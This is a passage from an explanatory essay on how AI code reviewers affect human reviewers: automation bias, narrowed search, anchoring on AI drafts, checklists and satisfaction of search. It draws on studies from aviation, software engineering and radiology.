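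share that gets through = AI's miss rate × developer's miss rate on patches the AI approved

To do as well as before, the developer must catch at least this share of the wrong patches that the AI approved:

1 − (developer's miss rate alone ÷ AI's miss rate)

Haiku at low effort missed 78% of wrong patches. A developer who caught 50% of wrong patches when working alone must catch about 36% (1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.78) of the ones Haiku missed to break even. If the developer gets somewhat careless but stays above 36%, the two together still catch more wrong patches overall than the developer did alone. A developer who drops to catching 30% of the ones Haiku missed would have done better without the AI.

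Opus at high effort missed 45% of wrong patches. A developer who misses 50% alone would therefore do better with Opus, even without checking anything it approved. This holds only because the developer's own miss rate is so high. A developer who misses 20% alone would have to catch 56% of the wrong patches that Opus approved to do as well with Opus as without it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the defects an AI misses are no harder for people to find than the rest. Imagine 100 wrong patches, half with easy defects and half with hard ones. The developer alone catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, 50 in all. Suppose the AI first catches 22, all of them easy, leaving 28 easy and 50 hard. A developer who works as carefully as before will catch about 32 of these 78, not 39. Matching the original total of 50 takes 28, so the developer can miss only 4 more before the total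 falls below 50, where the simpler calculation allowed 11. The refund defect is probably hard for both the AI and the developer to find.

The case for not checking at all after Opus depends on whether its rejections lead to real fixes. It doesn't depend on how hard the remaining defects are to find, because the developer isn't looking for them. Across all their settings, Shen and colleagues found that 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches described the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. An agent told to fix only what the review described would leave the defect in place in the other 59 cases. For Opus at high effort, 22 of its 30 rejections described the defect. If only those 22 lead to a real fix, 33 of the 55 wrong patches (60%) remain wrong after the AI review, and the developer has to catch one in six of them to break even.

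### Students, pilots and a machine that was sometimes wrong

Well before anyone reviewed code with AI, psychologists studied whether people check less when a machine is checking for them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka describes its design in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and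 map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students much worse on the events it missed but still improved their overall score. By these figures, students with the aid would have scored about 95 if they had been as watchful as the others on the twelve events where it failed. So they lost a bit more than half of the aid's potential benefit through over-reliance.

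The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which doesn't fit the explanation that they trusted it too much. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was about 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

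A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error, although these "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching students about omission and commission errors did reduce commission errors: they followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It had no effect on omission errors, the kind that an AI review with no comments encourages.

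Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

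### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it requires, comes largely from how people divide limited attention. It appears when people have other work to do at the same time, which draws their attention away from the automated task. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that automation bias depends on similar processes, and that a person can look at evidence that contradicts a machine without taking it in.

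This would explain how Skitka's students could doubt the aid and still miss what it missed. It also suggests that giving developers accurate error rates for their AI reviewer may not be enough. A developer with ten pull requests waiting can know that the reviewer misses half of the wrong patches and still look only at the ones where it left comments. Competition for developers' attention is probably growing. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools.

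Skitka's results don't fully fit this explanation, though. If the aid let students shift their attention to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. They also reported as much effort as the students without the aid. They may have used the attention to respond better to the events that the aid did announce, or the tracking measure may have been too noisy to show a gain.

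Researchers also disagree about what counts as complacency, because nobody can watch everything, and even someone who monitors well can miss an event. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this by calculating how often a person in a simulated flight should look at each task. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently, but they improved over time. Complacency should have made them worse as they got used to a machine that rarely failed, so they may have just been slow to learn where to look.

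### From cockpits to code

The colleague reviewing the billing function is in much the same position as the students. An imperfect machine has already checked for problems, and if it reports none, there may be none or it may have missed one. Better evidence is available to anyone who looks for it. It seems reasonable to expect the same kinds of error, but there are good reasons not to expect the same rates.

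The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong. Under the stopping rule, they had little excuse for skipping this check, because it took almost no effort and was nearly certain to work. With no such gauge for code, a developer may spend twenty minutes on a check and still miss the defect, so skipping it is much easier to defend.

The time available to respond also differs. A gauge in the red zone reset after ten seconds, so a student who was looking elsewhere missed the chance to respond. A pull request stays open until someone acts on it, and a team can usually reverse a bad merge. This should make developers less prone to errors from divided attention, at least when nobody is hurrying them.

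On the other hand, the students' aid missed only 6% of events, while the AI reviewers in the Django study missed between 45% and 78% of plausible-but-wrong patches. Developers who monitored such reviewers as loosely as the students monitored their aid would therefore let through a larger share of the problems. But developers may also notice how unreliable their reviewer is and watch it more closely, which the students had less reason to do.

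### Whether stopping early is a mistake

Many developers would say that stopping early is just good sense. Simon would have partly agreed, since he was describing how people with limited knowledge can behave reasonably. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research on the subject. They found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk, when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can do very well under uncertainty, when they don't. Reviewing a patch looks much more like uncertainty. The dollar figures for the billing function are invented, and a developer who tried to estimate them for every patch would waste a lot of time. A simple policy such as "approve small changes once the tests pass and the AI reports no problems" might well do better.

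Anthropic's experience with Claude Code seems to support this. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a blog post by the developer paddo, summarizes the company's account of its own process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. AI agents review every pull request, and a classifier sorts changes by risk to decide how much human approval, if any, each one needs. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic aimed to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions or production incidents, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

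These are good results, although Anthropic sells the product and several things changed at once. If merges doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by about a fifth. More importantly, a team reverts a change only when it notices a problem. When paddo had a second model review 51 changes that Claude had already passed, the second model found what paddo considered a serious bug in 29 of them. That is one person's log, and paddo may have sent the second model the changes that looked most doubtful. But a count of reverts would miss all of those bugs unless someone noticed them.

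The defense of satisficing is weakest here. Simon's house seller, not knowing what offers to expect, starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. This works because the seller learns something about the market from every offer. A developer often learns nothing from merging a patch, because code with a silent defect looks the same as code without one. If a developer lowers their standard a little and nothing bad seems to happen, they have good reason to lower it again. Few of the organisations in the LeadDev survey track the defects that reach production, so most would have trouble noticing that the standard had fallen too far.

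Stopping a review early is easiest to defend when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. If a button appears in the wrong place, someone will complain the same day, and the developer will learn that the last check was too light. But if a shop's billing code leaves a returned item on a customer's bill, the customer may not notice for months. Until someone does, each month's billing run will seem to confirm that the review was good enough.

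## How an AI's first answer narrows the search

A developer can spend a long time on a patch and still look in too few places. *Exploration* is how widely a developer searches the code for defects and looks for alternative solutions, and an AI model that answers first could narrow either search. If Copilot comments on the rounding and the variable names in the shop's billing function, the colleague will probably read those lines closely and may never open the code that stores refunds. When a finished function is already on the screen, developers may not think to check whether the shop has other code that calculates what a customer owes.

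### Reviewing with a list in hand

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on where reviewers look. The researchers analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals. The reviews covered six small programs of 75 to 528 lines, including a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list. Each program had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions, avoiding any as obvious as a crash. Most of the issues affected the code's quality rather than its function, such as duplicated code, overlong methods and documentation that didn't match the program. One was a logic bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

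The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers had only the code. In the second, they also had a review that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-line request. In the third, they instead had a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

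| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes taken (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

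The GPT-4 review made the final reviews longer, but it didn't help developers find more of the planted issues. Most of the issues it added were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6, although their ratings agreed only weakly. The AI review didn't save time either. If anything, developers who had one took longer, but the differences in time and confidence could easily be due to chance.

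Tufano and colleagues state that developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. Both figures can be right if the 89% is an average of each review's own percentage. Suppose one developer keeps all 4 issues on a short list (100%) and another keeps 8 of 14 on a long list (57%). Their average is 79%, but together they kept only 12 of 18 issues, or 67%. If so, developers rejected a larger share of the issues when GPT-4 gave them a long list. Neither figure measures over-reliance, since many of the comments were valid and a reviewer loses little by leaving a trivial one in.

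The more worrying comparison is between the 50% of planted issues that developers found and the 42% that GPT-4's reviews already contained on average. If developers kept all of those, they added only about 8 percentage points of their own. This is almost exactly the break-even case from the previous section. GPT-4 missed 58% of the issues and a developer alone missed 50%, so the developer had to catch about 14% of what GPT-4 missed (1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.58) to do as well as with no AI at all. If developers had caught half of what GPT-4 missed, as they did of the issues in general, they would have found 71% of them. (These sums mix means with medians, so they are rough.)

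Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI review first biased the developers. That may be right, but developers would also have ended up near 50% if GPT-4 had found only easy issues that they would have found anyway, and they had searched the rest of the code as carefully as ever. The experiment was also small, and by its statistical estimate, the GPT-4 review could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. With the review, a developer who finds half of the issues alone could find anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds of them.

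### Different reviewers, the same lines

The line counts are better evidence of narrowing. As a group, developers with the GPT-4 review commented on 23% fewer distinct lines than developers without it. The average developer commented on about the same number of lines in every condition, so developers with the GPT-4 review more often commented on the same lines as each other.

For example, three developers in each condition reviewed the Java version of a program that converts numbers. Those working unaided raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on, and each contributed at least one. Those who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues, and one developer raised none.

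Some of this overlap is automatic, because two developers who keep the same AI comment have both commented on the same line, wherever else they looked. Tufano and colleagues recorded comments and activity in the editor but could not track eye movements. They also had only about two reviews per program in each condition, and they report no statistical test of the drop from 484 lines to 371.

The developers went beyond the AI's list. Those with the GPT-4 review added an average of 4.7 issues to the ones they kept. Those with the complete review added 5.6, even though it already listed every planted issue. Developers working alone reported 7.7, but an AI review would presumably have listed some of those.

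A loss of variety matters when a team requires two approvals for each patch, but not when only one person reviews it. If two reviewers each find half of the defects and search independently, together they find three-quarters. If the same AI comments lead them both to the same half, the second reviewer finds no further defects. Since AI comments usually arrive first, both reviewers of the billing function would probably start from them.

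Research on human comments gives some reason to doubt that a list of comments makes people overlook other problems. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, who showed some reviewers an existing comment that pointed out one type of bug. The researchers expected these reviewers to overlook other types, but the reviewers didn't. The order in which reviewers read the code does affect what they find, however. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 practitioners and students in which people were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early than in one they inspected late. A list of AI comments may affect reviewers partly by suggesting an order of reading, much as a checklist does.

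### Since GPT-4

The experiment used GPT-4, which is now outdated. GPT-4's reviews missed more than half of the issues in programs of a few hundred lines, while the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found most of the known bugs in real projects. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, and Yang and colleagues still cited it in October 2026 as the controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect people's attention.

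A repeated study could find that a better AI makes a narrower search either less harmful or more so. A better AI review leaves fewer defects for the developer to find, so a narrower search misses fewer of them. But developers who have learned that the AI is usually right have more reason to stay on the lines it mentions. The complete review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment imitated a better AI, and developers who had it still commented on 16% fewer distinct lines than those working alone.

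The harm from a narrower search also depends on whether AI models and people notice the same things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had asked for. It also raised many that they hadn't, about 40% of which were meaningful. Such a list adds a lot to a reviewer's own search, but a reviewer who works through it instead of searching misses most of what a person would have noticed. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI review only after the human has finished.

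Later evidence supports the finding that AI help doesn't make reviewing faster. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a field experiment at Meta in late 2024, in which a tool turned reviewers' comments into AI-written patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. Yang and colleagues also mention a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close. These results fit better with reviewers spending their time checking what the AI wrote, which leaves less for the code it didn't mention, than with reviewers approving AI output without checking it.

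### Anchoring, fixation and premature closure

The other search is for solutions, and psychologists have several names for the ways a first answer can cut it short. *Anchoring* means staying close to the first answer seen, even when later evidence contradicts it. Suppose the customer who should have paid $40 complains about a bill for $90. The developer opens the agent's function, sees that it adds up every entry, and makes the smallest change that seems to handle refunds, which is to skip them. This changes only one line of the original, and the bill falls to $65, which is still wrong because the function has to subtract the refund.

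*Fixation* means being stuck in a single line of thinking. For example, a developer might decide that the database must have recorded a purchase twice and spend the afternoon looking for duplicates. The idea may have come from an AI, a colleague or the developer. Researchers don't always distinguish fixation from anchoring, and some count anchoring as a form of fixation.

*Premature closure*, a term from the study of medical diagnosis, means settling on an answer before considering the alternatives. The developer who merges the billing function because it passed one test, without asking how the shop records refunds, has done this. To an observer, premature closure looks the same as satisficing, and it too is sometimes reasonable.

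This can happen without AI. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 people reviewed a change that came with a suggested revision, labeled as the work of either a person or an AI. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect. Ready-made answers seem most tempting when they are hard to check, whoever wrote them. AI does change how often a developer has a ready-made answer to start from.

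### Counting biased actions

Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, measured how common such behavior was before AI assistants. They watched ten developers at an American start-up do their normal work for up to an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a program, and labeled those that seemed to show a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure from good reasoning. One developer kept changing function definitions when the programming environment only needed reloading. Another decided it would be easiest to collect some data by hand, and realized 18 minutes later that learning to write the query would have been easier.

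By this count, 953 of the actions (46%) showed some bias. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of these, compared with 31% of the other actions. (The abstract states that about 70% of actions showed a bias, but that seems to be the biased share of the actions that developers reversed.)

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with programmers who use AI. Seven students and seven professionals each worked on their own project for an hour with an AI assistant they chose, most often ChatGPT. The researchers sorted 90 biases into 15 categories and looked for them in 2,013 actions.

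| Actions | Number | Coded as biased | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving AI | 808 | 456 (56.4%) | 238 (29.5%) |
| Not involving AI | 1,205 | 527 (43.7%) | 267 (22.2%) |
| All | 2,013 | 983 (48.8%) | 505 (25.1%) |

The share of AI-related actions that were biased was 56.4%. The abstract mistakenly describes this figure as the share of biased actions that involved AI, which was 46%.

Zhou and colleagues found that the most frequent bias in AI-related actions was instant gratification, their term for preferring a quick result despite its later drawbacks. They saw it in 156 actions by 13 of the 14 participants. One participant doubted that ChatGPT's instructions for styling a web page would work but pasted them in anyway. The instructions overwrote the existing styles and broke the page, and the participant had to go back to ChatGPT to restore it.

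Fixation was less common, with 76 AI-related actions, but participants reversed 43.4% of these, the highest rate of any common category. One participant copied ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept running copies of the same code before she noticed that the file path was wrong. Another participant formed a bad first impression of ChatGPT when it gave a faulty answer to a debugging question. He dismissed its later suggestions, including the correct one, because it seemed to be "just providing the same thing again."

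These examples are more convincing than the percentages. Two researchers decided by discussion which actions showed a bias, and their definition was broad. For instance, they counted thanking ChatGPT as a bias called "humanization." If the label picked out bad decisions, one would expect participants to reverse the biased actions more often than the rest, but they reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions and 29.5% of all AI-related actions.

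There are reasons to discount the apparent exception, fixation. Zhou and colleagues tested about a dozen categories, so a difference this large would turn up somewhere by chance roughly one time in ten. The 76 actions also came from only seven people, and someone who runs the same broken code five times contributes five of them. The more basic problem is that a high rate of reversal is partly built into the label, because an observer can usually recognize fixation only once the idea has turned out to be wrong. A programmer who sticks with a correct hunch through several errors just looks persistent.

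Zhou and colleagues also coded their data with the earlier study's ten categories. The share of biased actions was almost the same, 47% with AI available and 46% in the earlier study. But participants who had AI reversed only 27% of their biased actions, while the earlier developers reversed 80%. AI may have helped people recover from bad decisions or make less harmful ones, or people may have noticed fewer of their mistakes before the hour was up. The two groups also differed in their tasks, their experience and the people who judged them, so the drop can't confidently be attributed to AI.

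It isn't clear that delegating more to AI makes fixation worse. Some of Zhou and colleagues' participants handed the hard thinking to the AI, while others did it themselves and delegated routine work. The second group tended to persist too rigidly. One of them disliked HTML, the language of web pages, and struggled unsuccessfully to build a dashboard without it.

### Whether solutions become more alike

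If programmers stay close to an AI's first answer, and AI models tend to give everyone similar answers, then programs written with AI should resemble each other. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) tested this by comparing solutions that people wrote with and without a language model. On algorithmic tasks, the solutions written with AI were more often correct but also more alike. They were more alike even among correct solutions, so the similarity was not just a result of having fewer wrong solutions, which can differ in more ways than correct ones.

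There was no such effect on system design tasks, where people had to plan a larger piece of software. On one of these tasks, a calendar application that handles scheduling conflicts, the solutions written with AI contained more unique ideas than those written without it. An AI may narrow the search most on problems that have a well-known textbook answer, because it will give that answer to everyone who asks.

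Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by comparing the code that people submitted to the same contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, from 2019 to mid-2026. One measure counted shared sequences of text, and the other used a language model's representation of what the code was for. The submissions became more alike in their wording. For example, more of them started random processes with the number 42, a programmers' joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that AI models have picked up. But Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches had become more alike.

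Unlike someone fixing a routine bug, Kaggle contestants have a strong reason to look past the first solution that works, because they are competing for rankings. Similarity of approach is also harder to measure than similarity of wording, so a real but modest convergence in approach could have gone undetected.

Researchers have studied fixation for longer in visual design, where the work requires many different ideas. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people who used an AI image generator produced fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. It also cites work by Doshi and Hauser, who found that AI improved individuals' creative output but made different people's output more similar. But according to *Inkspire* (2025), experiments on whether AI reduces or worsens design fixation have given contradictory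 results.

Doshi and Hauser's finding resembles the line counts in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. In both, each person does about as well as before, or better, and the loss appears only when someone compares several people's work. A developer therefore can't detect the loss from their own results.

Similarity between programs isn't always a problem. A shop needs a correct billing function, and gains nothing if its competitors calculate refunds differently. Similarity does harm when many programs share the same flaw, like the security hole that three different models put into every program that sent email. Similarity also makes agreement between two developers' solutions weaker evidence that either is correct.

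### Drafts that stay

A more direct sign of anchoring would be developers keeping an AI's first draft when they should change it. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) found that over 80% of the students in one course reused AI-generated code with little or no change. This may not be anchoring, because the assignment's code skeleton and explicit requirements left little to vary, and a student who gets a working answer has no obvious reason to rewrite it.

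Professional projects also accept many first versions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 54.9% of merged pull requests from agents went in exactly as first submitted. Most merged pull requests from humans also went in unrevised, and the pull requests that did need revision needed similar amounts in both groups. So reviewers of agents' code were about as willing to accept a first version as reviewers of human code. The figures don't count the drafts that the developer and the agent went through before submitting one.

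Evidence from after the merge is more suggestive. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes a study by Rahman and Shihab, who tracked how long code lasts before someone modifies it. Developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but when they did change it, they were more often correcting a mistake than adapting it to a new need. This pattern would appear if people leave AI drafts alone until something breaks, but also if agents mostly work on parts of a program that rarely need to change.

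Anchoring is easiest to see after an AI's answer has failed. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers tried to repair faulty code and submitted their fixes to a verifier, a program that checks whether code meets its specification. When an AI's fix didn't work, some submitted small variations of it in the hope that one would pass, without working out why the original had failed. Another participant got several suggested fixes at once, tried them one at a time, and gave up in frustration before reaching the correct one.

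Asking the AI to try again may not help, because models can anchor on their own drafts too. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared two ways of getting a second attempt from small code models. When the prompt included the model's failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt repeated the original problem without the failed program. The information given about the failure made little difference to how closely retries followed the draft, so the draft itself seems to be the cause. Starting afresh also produced more correct programs, although the advantage shrank in larger models, whose first attempts were better starting points. The advantage may disappear in the models that most developers use, which are far larger than the largest one tested (about 7 billion parameters).

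The experiment suggests an easy precaution for the shop's developer. If the agent's first repair of the billing function brings the total to $65, the developer may do better to open a new session and describe the whole problem, including how the shop stores refunds, than to reply that the total is still wrong.

### Programmers who kept exploring

The best evidence against a general narrowing comes from *ChatGPT* (Anderson, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a small study that recorded what programmers did in much more detail. The researchers gave ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, up to three hours to repair the registration feature of an unfamiliar web application with 35,000 lines of code. Five could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and all ten could search the web. The researchers coded the recordings for 21 problem-solving behaviors that were possible with or without AI, such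 as forming a hypothesis, breaking down the problem and reading error messages.

All 21 appeared in both groups. The groups also divided their time similarly. The ChatGPT group spent 69% of it understanding the problem, and the other group spent 67%. Three of the five students with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without. If ChatGPT had led students to skip understanding the code, these results should have shown a difference.

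Some behaviors were rarer among the students with ChatGPT. All five students without AI outlined their steps, but only one of those with ChatGPT did. Two others asked ChatGPT for a plan, and the remaining two never outlined one. Three students without AI reflected on their work, compared with one with AI. But all five students with ChatGPT ran their complete solution to test it, while only one of the others did, partly because fewer of them got that far. With five people in each group and 21 behaviors to compare, a few large gaps could appear by chance. Still, programmers normally weigh one approach against another while planning, so a loss at that stage would matter most for exploration.

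The students with ChatGPT also made larger changes at a time. They saved their files 134 times, compared with 290 for the others, and changed an average of 15 lines each time instead of 6. Larger steps give a programmer fewer occasions to reconsider, and a mistake in one can take a long time to find. One student asked ChatGPT how to connect two functions. ChatGPT misjudged what one of them was for, and the student made the change it recommended, considered that part finished and moved on. When an error appeared later, the student spent the next hour trying to find the cause. Asking ChatGPT didn't help, because the student based every question on the same misunderstanding.

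Another student used the same tool, ChatGPT, to recover from a similar problem. It had recommended changing the wrong part of the code because the student hadn't shown it all the relevant definitions. The student held off on the change, read more of the code and gave ChatGPT the missing definitions, and it then proposed the right solution. Later, when some changes had gone wrong, the student asked ChatGPT to list its recent recommendations, reviewed them and undid the mistake. Meanwhile, one of the students without AI misunderstood how the application's two halves communicated, never questioned that understanding and didn't finish.

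## What checklists help reviewers find and miss

A checklist can widen a review by prompting reviewers to consider problems that the patch and an AI's comments might not bring to mind. But it covers only what its author thought of, and a reviewer can tick an item after barely looking. Once every item is marked, the review looks finished, and a colleague who sees a full column of ticks will probably assume that someone has checked the code properly.

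### Experiments with code reviewers

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 67 professional Java developers review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The changes contained 22 defects in all. Some developers reviewed the code however they liked, and others had an 18-item checklist beside it. The rest used a guided version of the checklist, which took them through the code piece by piece and showed only the items relevant to each piece. The researchers made sure that at least one item matched each defect, but the items didn't show where the defects were.

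| | No list | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 29 | 23 | 15 |
| Defects found, small change (3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change A (9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change B (10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Defects found, all three changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Total minutes (mean) | 51 | 52 | 82 |

(The overall figures probably leave out developers without usable results for every change, so they are not simple averages of the rows above.)

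The overall differences could easily be due to chance. The guided list seemed to help with the small change, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in stress, mental effort and time spent. The ordinary checklist helped developers find defects faster in large change B. With so many comparisons, one or two such results could occur by chance.

The experiment was a weak test of whether lists help competent reviewers, because almost everyone did badly. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code, and 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. The guided list covered every defect, and developers using it could not continue until they had marked each item as checked. They still missed about 93% of the defects, so they must have marked many items as fine when the code was defective.

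*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may hurt performance in simpler ones. Data from Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues don't clearly show that pattern. Developers with the ordinary checklist did better than those without a checklist on the small change, but worse on one of the large changes.

A larger experiment suggests that much of a list's benefit comes from just naming a topic. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change with two security holes: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Some participants received no special instructions. The rest were told that the researchers were interested in security, and two groups of them also received a checklist, either a general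 security list or a shorter one tailored to the change and its two holes.

Participants who were told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the security holes. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, even though the tailored one was about as relevant as a list could be. The researchers measured only detection of these holes, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction made participants overlook other defects.

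Earlier results are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems than students without one and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite three experiments that found no significant difference, two of which involved written requirements instead of code.

Another approach gives reviewers a scenario to work through instead of a list of questions. For example, a reviewer of the shop's billing function might play the accountant who has to match each customer's bill to the shop's records, and would therefore have to open those records, where the refunds are. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite two studies in which reviewers with scenarios did better than reviewers with checklists. Other studies found no advantage, and in one of them reviewers preferred the checklist.

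### Forgetting, novices and experts

Checklists are most useful for things that people know but forget. Once a customer complains about a refund, the shop can add "Does the total subtract refunds?" to its checklist for billing code. The next developer to change that code may never have heard of the complaint, but will still think about refunds. The OWASP foundation, which publishes security guidance, keeps a similar checklist. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which outsiders were nearly three times as likely to find a new security hole in software whose developers had not followed the OWASP checklist. This is only a correlation, and developers who follow checklists may be more careful in general.

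Checklists probably help novices more than experts, because novices don't yet have a routine. Experiments with students have found that checklists help guide their reviews. Even in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment, developers with the ordinary checklist reported less mental effort on the most complex change.

Expert reviewers tend to choose what to look at next based on what they have just learned. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes a study that observed these opportunistic strategies in reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good. A fixed checklist could interrupt this process, and research on radiologists' use of checklists for a related problem gives some reason to think it does.

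### Finding one problem and missing the next

Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search* for a tendency to miss a second abnormality in an image after finding a first. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) was the first laboratory study of this tendency. When the researchers added an artificial nodule, a small lump, to chest X-rays, readers became less accurate at detecting the abnormalities that were already there, although that part of the image had not changed.

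Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested whether people miss a hard target more often when an easy one is also present. They used photographs of forests containing partly transparent faces, some easy to spot and some hard. Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% of the hard faces when there was no other face in the picture, but only 48.1% when there was also an easy one. Eighteen radiologists doing the same task found 68.5% without an easy face and 50.0% with one.

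Stopping early seems to explain part of the effect. The untrained participants gave up after an average of 16.5 seconds when they found nothing, but after 12.8 seconds when they found only the easy face. Those who searched longer after finding a face tended to show a smaller effect.

*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence for two other explanations: people look for more of whatever they have just found, and a first discovery uses up attention. In one experiment it describes, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Telling people to keep searching may not help much if they have already looked at what they missed.

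The effect doesn't always appear. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the chest experiment with 20 radiologists and modern digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015). Adding a nodule no longer reduced the radiologists' accuracy or shortened their search, but it did make them more reluctant to report anything else. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (2020) that the usual way of calculating the effect can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Researchers often count only the cases in which people found the easy target first, which discards cases where the hard target happened to be quite visible. When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. Hollingworth and colleagues applied a similar correction and still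 found the effect.

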